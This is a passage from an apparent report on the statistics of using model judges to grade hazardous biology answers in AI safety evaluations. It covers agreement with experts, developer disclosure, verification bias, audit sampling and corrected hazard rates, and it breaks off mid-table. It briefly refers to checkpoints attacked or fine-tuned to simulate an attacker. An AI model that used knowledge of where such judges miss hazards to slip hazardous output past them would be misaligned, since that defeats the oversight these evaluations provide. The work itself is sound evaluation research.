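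Dev and colleagues also compared the judge's error with that of people without expertise. Three research assistants, with at most an introductory college course in biology, each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. Their average error was 0.187, about 5 percentage points more than GPT-4.1's. After the team controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The team calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only a difference of 8 points or more.

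The report's cost ratio comes from the same comparison. Each assistant needed about four hours at $60 an hour, or $240, while GPT-4.1 graded the set in 16 seconds for about 16 cents. That makes the judge 1,500 times cheaper than a non-expert at RAND's rates, or 400 times cheaper than a crowdworker. Experts would presumably cost more, so the ratio against them would be higher.

But the ratio leaves out the cost of the expert grades needed to check the judge, as Dev and colleagues acknowledge. At 16 cents for 48 answers, a judge would grade the 10,000 answers in the invented example for about $33. The 400 expert gradings would take 33 hours and cost $2,000 even at the assistants' rate, so nearly all of the money would go to checking the judge.

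In an earlier RAND report, Persaud and colleagues, who created BioTAQ, made the stronger claim that, in preliminary investigations, their judge appeared to apply the rubrics as well as human experts. The 2026 report provides part of the more rigorous study they called for by measuring how far several judges are from the experts' average. It does not settle whether judges match experts, because the people it compares with the judges are not experts. A direct test would check, for each expert, whether that expert or the judge comes closer to the average of the other two experts.

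### Finding out why judge and experts differ

When a judge and several experts often disagree, the judge may be too generous overall, it may misread a few particular questions, or the grades may be noisy. A stricter prompt could fix the generosity and a better rubric could fix the misreadings, but neither would do much about noise. Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute propose a regression that distinguishes these causes.

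They explain it through a fictional researcher who grades answers from 1 to 10 and has a judge grade the same ones. The regression assumes that each grade reflects a hidden score on a continuous scale, which a series of cutpoints divides into the ten grades. In one of its fuller versions,

hidden score = average + grader + model + question + (grader × question).

The grader term measures how generous a person or judge is overall. The model term measures how good the tested model's answers are, and the question term measures how easy the question is. The last term measures disagreement specific to one question. For instance, if a judge is generous only on question 4, the last term will be high for that judge on question 4, while the judge's grader term stays near zero.

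The method is Bayesian. It starts with broad assumptions about how large each effect might be and uses the grades to narrow them to a range of plausible values. The researcher fits versions with and without a given term, checks which predicts the grades better, and then checks whether the range for the effect excludes zero. The researcher can also use the same analysis to answer the original question of which of two models gives better answers, while allowing for the graders' habits.

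The approach also makes agreement figures more informative. In one simulated case, two models answered four questions 25 times each, and Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, meaning that agreement was worse than chance. The regression shows that human graders scored consistently higher than the judges and that hardly any disagreement was specific to particular questions. Alpha was much higher when Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's general tendency to score high or low and recalculated it, so the graders had mostly disagreed about how strictly to grade. The regression also produces a range for alpha, which is useful when experts have graded only a few hundred answers. With 400 random answers from the invented example, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.4 to 0.7.

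Evaluators can add further terms to the regression. An interaction between grader and model shows whether a judge favours answers from models in its own family, and in a test of attacked checkpoints it could show whether the judge is more generous to some checkpoints than to others. Estimating the effect of answer length separately for each grader shows whether the judge rewards length more than the experts do. When several experts grade, the regression can treat them as members of one group. This pulls the estimates for an expert with few gradings toward the group's average, which makes them less erratic.

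All of the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples show how the method works but are not evidence about how real judges behave. The regression also measures only how experts and judges differ, not which of them is right.

The simplest version describes a judge by a single grader effect, its general tendency to give higher or lower grades, usually in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). For yes-or-no grades of rare hazards, this effect carries over to new answers no better than kappa does, because it changes with the hazard rate. In the invented example, the judge flags 8.75% of answers and the experts flag 5%, a difference of +0.60 in log-odds. Dubois and colleagues mention a common rule that treats differences below about 0.18 as negligible, so this judge would clearly count as flagging too often. For the same judge, the difference is zero at a hazard rate of 20% and −0.30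 at 50%, where the judge appears to flag too rarely.

A small change solves this. The evaluator can make the judge's flag the outcome and use the expert's grade as a predictor. For the example's judge, the result is

log-odds of a flag = −2.94 + 4.33 × (1 if the expert marked the answer hazardous, otherwise 0).

For harmless answers this gives −2.94, which corresponds to a 5% chance of a flag, or 95% specificity. For hazardous answers it gives 1.39, or 80% sensitivity. The evaluator can then add answer length, the checkpoint or the type of question to see where either figure changes. However, with only 20 hazardous answers among 400 random gradings, the data could support at most one or two such comparisons for sensitivity.

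### What developers disclose about their graders

Readers of a safety evaluation can use these measures only if the developer publishes them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives little detail about how well its judge agreed with experts. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss on long-form biological questions, and OpenAI used the results as part of its evidence that releasing the weights was acceptable. The judge was a version of o1-preview from before OpenAI added safety measures. OpenAI reports "validating agreement with a trusted biosecurity expert" and then adjusting the rubric and the judge in response to the expert's feedback.

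The card does not report how closely the judge and the expert agreed, how many answers the expert graded or how the company chose them. It also does not report whether the expert graded new answers after the adjustments. This matters because a judge tends to agree better with an expert on the answers its developer used to improve it. With only one expert, nobody can tell whether the judge learned to recognise accurate biology or that person's habits.

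OpenAI asked the evaluation organisations METR and SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it had fine-tuned the model to simulate an attacker. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The recommendations that the card describes cover the attacker's assumed resources, the choice of tests, the human baselines and the training set-up, but not the judge.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard that would require more. It has 28 criteria for how developers should report chemical and biological tests in the documents they publish alongside new models. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For every test, the developer should explain how it created the grading criteria and checked their quality. What else it should report about grading depends on who did the grading.

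| If people graded the answers | If a model graded the answers |
|---|---|
| Who were the graders? | Which model was the judge, and did the developer modify it? |
| How did they grade? | How did the automated grading work? |
| How closely did they agree with each other? | Did the developer compare the judge with people or with other judges? |

A developer earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. The information has to be in the model report, so details that appear only in a separate paper don't count. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a bad judge.

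The two checklist questions in the last row of the table call for more detail about human graders than about model judges. A report should give the level of agreement for human graders, but for a judge it need only say whether a comparison took place, and a comparison with another model judge would count. On a literal reading, the answer for the gpt-oss card can be yes because the company compared its judge with an expert, but readers still can't estimate how many hazardous answers the judge missed.

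Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts scored the report independently, and then all three authors settled the disagreements. The companies could comment on the result.

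Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and partly met another 8, while no report met the remaining 7. Individual tests did much worse. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 8 of the 22 criteria that applied to its long-form biological questions, a test OpenAI also ran on gpt-oss. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The criteria cover all kinds of detail besides grading, including the number of questions and the human baseline. The counts are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

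One of their examples shows how much a scoring rule can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, using a version in which the model picks a single correct option. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends asking for all the correct options, and under that rule o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version hid a real difference between the models. A judge that accepts vague answers could also hide such differences on open-ended questions, and readers would be even less likely to notice.

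Developers sometimes have good reasons for withholding details of a biological test. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out sensitive material if it shares the material with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that publicly confirms the relevant facts. But a useful account of a judge's accuracy needs very little sensitive detail, and nothing that would help anyone build a weapon. It would consist of the four counts in the table of judge and expert grades, ideally with refusals listed separately, along with the number of experts and how the developer chose the answers they graded.

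## What goes wrong when experts see only flagged answers

Sending experts only flagged answers seems sensible for two reasons. Hazardous answers are rare, so experts who read at random spend almost all their time on harmless text. The judge also flags most of the hazardous answers, so the flagged set is the best place to look for them. In the invented example, experts find about nine times as many hazardous answers by grading flagged answers as by grading the same number of random ones.

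Both premises are true in the example, but the conclusion holds only for an evaluator who wants to collect hazardous answers. An evaluator who wants to measure the hazard rate also has to count the hazardous answers the judge missed. Experts who see only flagged answers never see those misses, so they can't test the second premise, even though flag-only review depends on it.

### What experts can learn from flags

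If experts read all 875 flagged answers, they find the 400 hazardous ones. If they read a random 400 of the flagged answers instead, the 95% interval for the share of flags that are correct is about 42% to 49%, or roughly 370 to 430 hazardous answers among the 875. Either way, the evaluator gets a sound lower bound on the number of hazardous answers in the whole set. Reporting that lower bound as the hazard rate is a mistake, because it gives 4% when the true rate is 5%.

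Reading more flagged answers does not help, because experts who read every one would give exactly the same grades in each of the four situations below.

| Hazardous answers among the unflagged | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity | True hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95.1% | 4% |
| 100 (the example) | 80% | 95.0% | 5% |
| 400 | 50% | 94.8% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 94.5% | 14% |

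Specificity hardly changes from row to row because harmless answers far outnumber the possible misses. An evaluator who is sure that hazardous answers are a small minority can therefore estimate specificity quite well from flags alone, but sensitivity could still be almost anything.

In Pencharz and colleagues' petunia study, experts regraded only the plans that the judge had rated feasible. This revealed that the judge's ratings were far too generous, but not how often it wrongly marked plans down.

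### Verification bias in medical testing

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available way of finding out who has the disease. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) describes the error that results when only some patients get the reference standard and the test result influences which ones. The paper calls this error partial verification bias, and it is also known as work-up bias or referral bias.

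Sometimes doctors cannot check every patient against the reference standard. If a PET scan shows that oesophageal cancer has spread, they can take a tissue sample from the spot that lights up, but if the scan shows nothing, they do not know where to sample. In other cases the reference standard is too risky for patients who seem healthy. For example, doctors consider it unethical to perform angiography (an invasive X-ray of the blood vessels) on people with a low risk of a blood clot in the lung.

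The bias arises when researchers leave the unchecked patients out of the analysis. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 people. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans have a biopsy, compared with three quarters of those with abnormal scans, so most of the missed cancers are not in the data. After correcting for this, sensitivity falls to 57%. Specificity rises from 58% to 91%, because the people without a biopsy are mostly healthy people with normal scans.

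In the extreme case, experts see only flagged answers. A naive calculation then gives any judge a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, because every answer it counts has a flag. Few evaluators would publish that specificity, but the sensitivity comes from the same faulty comparison.

### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. As de Groot and colleagues explain, researchers calculate what share of the checked patients with a positive test have the disease, then apply that share to the unchecked patients with a positive test. They do the same for negative tests, then calculate accuracy as if everyone had received the reference standard.

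For a model judge, let *F* and *U* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. Let *p* be the share of checked flagged answers that experts grade as hazardous, and *m* the same share among checked unflagged answers. Then

corrected sensitivity = *pF* / (*pF* + *mU*).

Suppose the evaluator in the example has experts check a random 300 of the 875 flagged answers and a random 100 of the 9,125 unflagged ones. On average, they find 137 hazardous answers among the flagged and 1.1 among the unflagged. The evaluator would conclude from these 400 gradings alone that the judge catches 99% of hazardous answers and leaves only 38% of harmless ones unflagged. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 400 hazardous answers among the flagged (137/300 × 875) and 100 among the unflagged (1.1/100 × 9,125). The corrected sensitivity is then 400/500, or 80%, and the corrected specificity is 95%, which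 are the true values. The same totals also give a corrected hazard rate.

If experts check no unflagged answers, *m* has no value and the formula gives no result.

The correction assumes that whether experts check an answer depends only on the judge's verdict. Among flagged answers, experts must be as likely to check a hazardous answer as a harmless one, and the same must hold among unflagged answers. The checked flags are then representative of all flags, so reviewing only flagged answers can correctly estimate the share of flags that are right.

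This assumption fails easily. An evaluator trying to use expert time well might pick the 100 unflagged answers that look most suspicious. If these are four times as likely to be hazardous as a random unflagged answer, the corrected estimate is about 400 misses and a sensitivity of 50%. If the evaluator instead picks short, simple answers that are a quarter as likely to be hazardous, the estimate is about 25 misses and a sensitivity of 94%. The true sensitivity is 80% in both cases. The evaluator cannot detect the error from the gradings, because that would require knowing which of the unchecked answers are hazardous.

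The analysis can also account for other recorded information that affects selection. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, includes imaging and clinical information in the correction because both influence which patients have a tissue examination. An evaluator could similarly apply the correction separately to groups of answers with similar judge scores. For more complicated patterns, de Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing result several times with plausible values so that the final estimate reflects the uncertainty. None of these methods can correct for selection that depended on something nobody recorded, such as an evaluator's hunch. Drawing answers at random within each group ensures that selection depends only on recorded information. Catalog of Bias' *Verification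 bias* also recommends checking a random sample and advises caution with statistical corrections.

### When experts find few or no misses

The corrected sensitivity of 80% is an average over many possible samples. Any one sample contains a whole number of misses, and with 100 unflagged answers there are very few. The table assumes that experts confirm 137 of the 300 flagged answers each time.

| Misses found among 100 unflagged answers | How often this happens | Estimated misses in the full set | Corrected sensitivity |
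|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 91 | 81% |
| 2 | 20% | 183 | 69% |
| 3 or more | 10% | 274 or more | 59% or less |

One time in three, experts find no misses and the correction gives the judge a perfect score. This is weak evidence, because when a random sample of *n* answers contains no hazardous ones, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 100 answers that is 3%, or 274 misses among the unflagged, which would mean the judge's sensitivity is only 59%. Experts would need to check about 270 unflagged answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100 misses.

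Cronin and Vickers found this problem in published medical research. One study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 received the reference examination, which found no cases that the test had missed. A single missed case would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

In a study of prostate cancer screening, the corrected results implied that no men under 60 with very low levels of the blood marker PSA had cancer. Few of these men would have had a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers estimate that the study included about 2,300 such men. Using another trial, in which men had biopsies regardless of PSA level, they suggest that well over 100 of the 2,300 might have had cancer.

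They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. Only 10% of the 5,000 received the reference standard, mostly those with high test results. The area under the curve, their measure of accuracy, is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Its true value was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. They calculated that a study of only 100 people would have been about as precise if everyone had received the reference standard.

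Confidence intervals can be misleading here too. In the simulation, 95% intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws samples from the observed data. If the data contain no misses, the redrawn samples won't either, so sensitivity will be 100% in all of them. An evaluator whose sample contains no misses should instead report the upper limit on the share of misses.

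### Sampling discarded documents in legal cases

Lawyers use similar checks on a larger scale. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and hand over the relevant ones. Search terms or a trained classifier select the documents that people review, and the rest go unread. Lawyers call the share of relevant documents they find "recall", which corresponds to a model judge's sensitivity.

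*Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which Blair and Maron had lawyers and paralegals search documents about a train accident for 51 requests. The searchers continued until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found 20% on average. The results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake a high share of relevant results for a sign that they have found most of the relevant documents.

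The usual remedy is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. Grossman and Cormack recommend drawing 400 documents that were selected for handover, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software discarded. An expert reads all 2,400 in shuffled order without knowing which group each came from. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, they calculate that at most 0.23% of the discarded documents are. In the invented example, 0.23% of the unflagged answers would be 21 misses, so the judge's sensitivity would be at least 95%. But reading 1,600 answers would take cleared experts 133 hours, and the budget covers 33 hours.

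A judge can miss a large share of hazardous answers even when only a small percentage of the answers it leaves unflagged are hazardous. Similarly, if 1% of a document collection is relevant, a search that finds nothing leaves a discard pile that is only 1% relevant. Evaluators should therefore convert the percentage into a count and compare it with the number of hazardous answers the judge caught. In the example, only 1.1% of unflagged answers are hazardous, but that is 100 answers, a quarter as many as the judge caught.

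The 2023 order in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, an Illinois patent case published on FindLaw, depended on this point. Deal Genius had handed over 54 emails after a court-ordered search. It then sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found 2 relevant ones, or 0.08%. The special master, appointed by the court to settle such disputes, estimated from this rate that about 530 of the 662,502 discarded documents were relevant. With only 2 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% interval would run from about 70 to 2,000.

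A new search term then turned up 28 more documents in the pile, all relevant and none in the sample. The special master thought this cast doubt on the elusion test, and he ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search term. But even a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten, because it covers only 0.4% of the pile. A random sample can estimate roughly how many relevant documents remain, but it is a poor way to find a few particular ones.

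More hits allow a more useful estimate. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, a guide to technology-assisted review for legal practitioners, works through an invented case in which reviewers have found 4,000 relevant documents and discarded about 100,000. They sample 1,078 of the discarded documents and find 3 relevant ones. That suggests they missed between 60 and 810 relevant documents, which puts recall between 83% and 99%. The range is wide, but it rules out the kind of failure Blair and Maron found.

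### Replacing experts on the unflagged answers

An evaluator who cannot afford hundreds of expert gradings of unflagged answers might give them to non-experts or a second model. In medicine, using a weaker reference standard for some patients is called differential verification. De Groot and colleagues illustrate it with a study that tested whether patients who can fully straighten an elbow can safely go without an X-ray. The researchers planned X-rays for patients who failed the test and a telephone call 7 to 10 days later for those who passed. A call was less likely than an X-ray to reveal a fracture. However, 181 patients who passed had an X-ray anyway, and a correction based on them showed that passing gave less certainty that there was no fracture than the study had reported, and less than the desired 97%.

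The same could happen with a second judge. If it read all the unflagged answers in the example and recognised half of the 100 hazardous ones, without any false alarms, the evaluator would count 50 misses and the first judge's sensitivity would appear to be 89%. A second model is useful for finding misses, but estimating their number requires expert grades on a random sample.

Another approach is to learn what hazardous answers look like from the ones experts have confirmed, then search the unflagged answers for similar ones. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled learning, because the data contain confirmed positives and a mixed pool of unlabelled cases. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that treating the whole pool as negative would bias the results. They study judges that choose the better of two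 answers, when people have confirmed only some of those choices.

Their method uses a fixed model to turn each pair of answers into a vector (a list of numbers) representing how the preferred answer differs from the other. It then matches the confirmed choices with the most similar unchecked ones, leaving part of the unchecked pool unmatched. If an unchecked choice matches poorly, the method reverses the judge's decision. Zhang and colleagues prove that the method can recover correct choices from the pool, but the proof assumes that correct choices share a direction in the vector space and that wrong ones are clearly separate. It also requires that the matched share of the pool not exceed the share of choices that are correct, which is unknown.

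These conditions are doubtful for hazardous answers, because the hazards a judge misses may differ from those it catches. In the earlier variant of the example, the judge did well on textbook-like hazards and badly on those the rubric barely covered. The barely covered hazards would make up 21% of the confirmed hazards but 83% of the misses. A search for answers that resemble the confirmed hazards would therefore mostly look for textbook-like ones. It could still give experts useful leads, but it could not show that few misses remain.

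### A judge tuned to miss very little

Flag-only review is easiest to defend when the judge misses almost no hazardous answers. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for mathematical proofs. Models can now produce far more proofs than mathematicians can check, and few proofs of hard problems are valid. Nie and colleagues therefore limit the share of valid proofs that a judge may reject, for example to 5%, and then try to make it reject as many invalid ones as possible. Experts read only the proofs that pass. When the judge screens for dangerous knowledge instead, hazardous answers correspond to valid proofs, and flagged answers correspond to the proofs that pass to experts.

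They measure the cost as the average number of answers that experts must read for each hazardous one they confirm:

reviews per confirmed case = 1 + (1 − *h*)(1 − specificity) / (*h* × sensitivity),

where *h* is the hazard rate. For the example's judge, this is 1 + (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.80), or 2.19, the same as 875 flags divided by 400 hazardous answers. If the evaluator made the judge more cautious so that it caught 95% of hazardous answers, it would also flag more harmless ones. The cost then depends on how much specificity the judge loses.

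Nie and colleagues' results give some idea of how many bad answers a model judge might miss. On 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, they asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for 16 verdicts per solution and rejected a solution if enough were negative. When they allowed this method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected only 38% of invalid ones. Their method, OSVerify, raised this to 70%. It splits a solution into parts, has a model list possible errors in each, and then has a model check every listed error separately. It rejects the solution only if this check confirms that an error is serious. Further training of the error checker raised the figure to 90%.

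The table applies these rounded rates to the invented example. They are not estimates for biology or chemistry.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged answers | Reviews per confirmed case | Expert time to read every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 875 | 2.2 | 73 hours |
| 95% | 90% | 1,425 | 3 | 119 hours |
| 95% | 70% | 3,325 | 7 | 277 hours |
| 95% | 38% | 6,365 | 13.4 | 530 hours |

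Even the best of the three cautious judges flags more than three times as many answers as the budget of 400 covers. Newer models may do better, because Nie and colleagues deliberately used fairly weak ones. But they chose the cutoffs using the test solutions themselves, which makes these results somewhat optimistic.

An evaluator has to set the cutoff in advance using cases with known answers. Nie and colleagues tried this with 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. To limit rejections of valid solutions to 5%, they set the cutoff so that the judge would reject at most one of the 100, which leaves a margin for chance. OSVerify then rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions in the test set and 45 of 58 invalid ones. The observed 4% is within the limit, but with only 50 valid solutions the true rate could be between about 0.5% and 14%.

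An evaluator of dangerous knowledge would likewise need about 100 answers that experts have already graded as hazardous. At a hazard rate of 5%, finding them by random sampling would take about 2,000 gradings, five times the budget. Collecting them from earlier flags would take fewer gradings, but the set would lack the kinds of answers that the judge tends to miss. The known cases must also resemble the new ones, because a cutoff that works for one attacked checkpoint may miss more hazardous answers on another. Setting the judge to flag more answers reduces the number of misses, but experts still need to grade some unflagged answers to estimate how many remain.

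### When flags are enough

Flag-only review suits mathematicians who want valid proofs, because each confirmed proof is valuable no matter how many others the judge rejected. It also suits an evaluator whose decision depends on a single confirmed case. Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model's weights if any attack makes it give a hazardous answer. In the example, ten random flags would contain at least one hazardous answer 99.8% of the time, and an expert could read them in 50 minutes. Ten random answers from the full set would include no hazardous ones 60% of the time. Because a single finding would block the release, a second expert should confirm it.

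Confirmed flags can also show that a model exceeds a limit on the hazard rate, but they can't show that it meets the limit. If the developer's limit is 3%, the confirmed flags alone show that the model exceeds it, because they give a rate of 4%. If the limit is 4.5%, the model appears to pass, although the true rate is 5%.

Flag-only review also cannot show that an attack failed. If experts reject every flag from a checkpoint, they have shown only that those flags were false alarms. The judge may have missed hazardous answers that the experts never read, so the developer cannot use the result as evidence that the weights are safe to release.

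## Random audits and corrected hazard rates

An audit sample, which draws on both flagged and unflagged answers, gives a valid estimate of the hazard rate even if the evaluator ignores the judge. The judge's grades on the unaudited answers can make the estimate more precise, although some ways of using them make it less precise.

Evaluators can correct the hazard rate by weighting the expert grades, adjusting for the judge's error rates or subtracting the judge's average error. In the invented example, where 500 of 10,000 answers are hazardous and experts grade 400, each method gives about 5% on average. The methods differ in how far a single audit's estimate can be from 5% and in what they assume about the judge. None corrects for the experts' own errors, so with the expert error rates assumed earlier, all three would converge on 5.45%.

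### Weighting expert grades by selection probability

The simplest estimate uses only the expert grades. An expert-graded answer that had a 1 in 25 chance of being selected counts as 25 answers. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each grade's weight is 1 divided by the answer's chance of being selected.

Suppose the evaluator randomly draws ten of the 250 answers from each checkpoint. Every answer then has a 4% chance of selection, so every grade has a weight of 25. Experts find 20 hazardous answers on average, which represent an estimated 500 across all the answers. Because the weights are equal, the estimated hazard rate is the share of hazardous answers among the 400 sampled.

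The weights matter when the probabilities differ. In the Begg–Greenes example, experts checked 300 of the 875 flagged answers and 100 of the 9,125 unflagged ones, so a flagged answer has a weight of 2.92 and an unflagged one a weight of 91.25. Weighting the hazardous answers that experts find on average gives

137 × 2.92 + 1.1 × 91.25 = 500.

An evaluator who forgot the weights would report that 138 of 400 answers, or 35%, were hazardous.

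The method is right on average because a hazardous answer with a 4% chance of selection adds 25 to the count if selected and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is exactly one. This holds however good or bad the judge is, provided that every answer had some chance of selection and the evaluator recorded that chance. Flag-only review doesn't meet this condition because unflagged answers have no chance of selection.

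Large weights make the estimate noisy. With a weight of 91.25, each miss that experts find adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimated hazard rate. With 400 answers drawn with equal probability, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

### Undoing the judge's error rates

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from its raw rate, which in the example is 0.05 + 0.75*h*, where *h* is the hazard rate. Solving for *h* gives the general formula

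hazard rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the example's figures, this is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0375 / 0.75, which is 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges, using expert grades to estimate the sensitivity and specificity.

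When hazards are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If the evaluator assumes a specificity of 93% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate is 0.0175 / 0.73, or 2.4%, less than half the true rate. At an assumed 91%, the expected number of false alarms exceeds the judge's total number of flags, so the estimated hazard rate is negative. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate much less.

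| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% (both correct) | 5.0% |
| 70% | 95% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 95% | 4.4% |
| 80% | 97% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 93% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 91% | −0.4% |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a formula that explains the difference:

error = [*h* × (true − assumed sensitivity) − (1 − *h*) × (true − assumed specificity)] / (assumed sensitivity + assumed specificity − 1).

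At a hazard rate of 5%, an error in specificity changes the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, because there are 19 harmless answers for every hazardous one. Assuming a specificity of 93% when it is actually 95% lowers the estimate by 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.73, or 2.6 points. At a hazard rate of 50%, the same error would lower the estimate by only 1.4 points, to 48.6%.

A two-point mistake is quite likely, too. The 400 expert gradings include about 380 harmless answers, enough to place the judge's specificity between about 92% and 97%. Any honest interval for the corrected hazard rate has to include this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues start from the following approximation for the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

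variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *h*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *h*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)².

Here *r* is the raw rate among the *n* answers that only the judge has graded, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. The experts' sample contains *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ hazardous answers. In the example, *n* is 9,600, *m*₀ is 380 and *m*₁ is 20, so the three terms in the square brackets are 0.0000083, 0.0001128 and 0.0000200. Four fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate. Dividing the sum of the terms by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points.

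To calculate the interval, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one wrong judgement to the counts for each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Sensitivity becomes 17 of 22 instead of 16 of 20, and specificity becomes 362 of 382. After a similar adjustment to the raw rate and a small shift of the centre, the 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 8.4%. If the evaluator treated the judge's error rates as exactly known, the interval would run from 4.2% to 5.8%, which is far narrower than 400 gradings can justify.

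The corrected estimate is also less precise than the share of answers the experts graded hazardous, which has a standard error of 1.1 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction improves on the same expert grades alone, assuming unlimited judge grades. A judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity helps only if the hazard rate is between about 6% and 94%. The example's judge, with 80% sensitivity, would need a specificity of nearly 98% to help at a hazard rate of 5%.

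### Subtracting the judge's average error

The evaluator can also correct the raw rate without estimating the judge's error rates, by measuring how far off the judge is on average. In a typical random sample of 400 answers, the judge flags 35 and experts mark 20 as hazardous, so the judge's rate is too high by 15/400, or 3.75 percentage points. Subtracting that from the raw rate of 8.75% gives 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as prediction-powered inference, and its estimates are right on average even if the judge is very inaccurate.

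When selection probabilities differ, each of the judge's errors needs the same weight as its answer. In an audit of 300 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, experts find 163 false alarms and 1.1 misses on average. After weighting, these represent 475 false alarms and 100 misses, so the judge overcounts hazardous answers by 375, which is again 3.75% of all answers. Without weights, the average error would be 40 points, and the corrected hazard rate would be about −32%.

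With the example's judge, the basic version has a standard error of 1.2 points and is still less precise than the expert grades alone. The judge and the experts disagree on 5.75% of answers, while only 5% are hazardous, so the average disagreement is slightly harder to estimate precisely than the hazard rate.

A refined version called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge less influence. It starts from the experts' share of hazardous answers and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the other answers and its rate in the sample:

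hazard rate = experts' share + weight × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the basic version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for the example is about 0.43. Suppose that by chance the sample contains 8 more false alarms than usual, so the judge flags 43 of the 400 answers (10.75%), compared with 8.67% of the rest. Experts still mark 20 answers (5%) as hazardous. The basic version subtracts the whole difference in flag rates from 5% and gives 2.9%. A weight of 0.43 gives 4.1%. Fewer than half of the judge's flags are right, so an unusual number of flags should move the estimate by less than half of that difference.

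Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that three methods reach the best possible precision in large random samples when both judge and expert give yes-or-no grades. The first is PPI++ with the best weight. The second is maximum likelihood, which finds the hazard rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed grades most probable. The third replaces each judge grade with the share of answers with that grade that experts found hazardous, so every flagged answer counts as 45.7% hazardous and every unflagged one as 1.1%. The total is 875 × 0.457 + 9,125 × 0.011, or 500, which is the same calculation as the Begg–Greenes correction. Chen and colleagues also prove that basic prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the judge is imperfect but better than chance.

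The table applies their formulas to the example. It assumes 400 answers drawn with equal probability and an audit whose results happen to match the averages.

| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted expert grades alone | 1.1 points | 3.2% to 7.6% |
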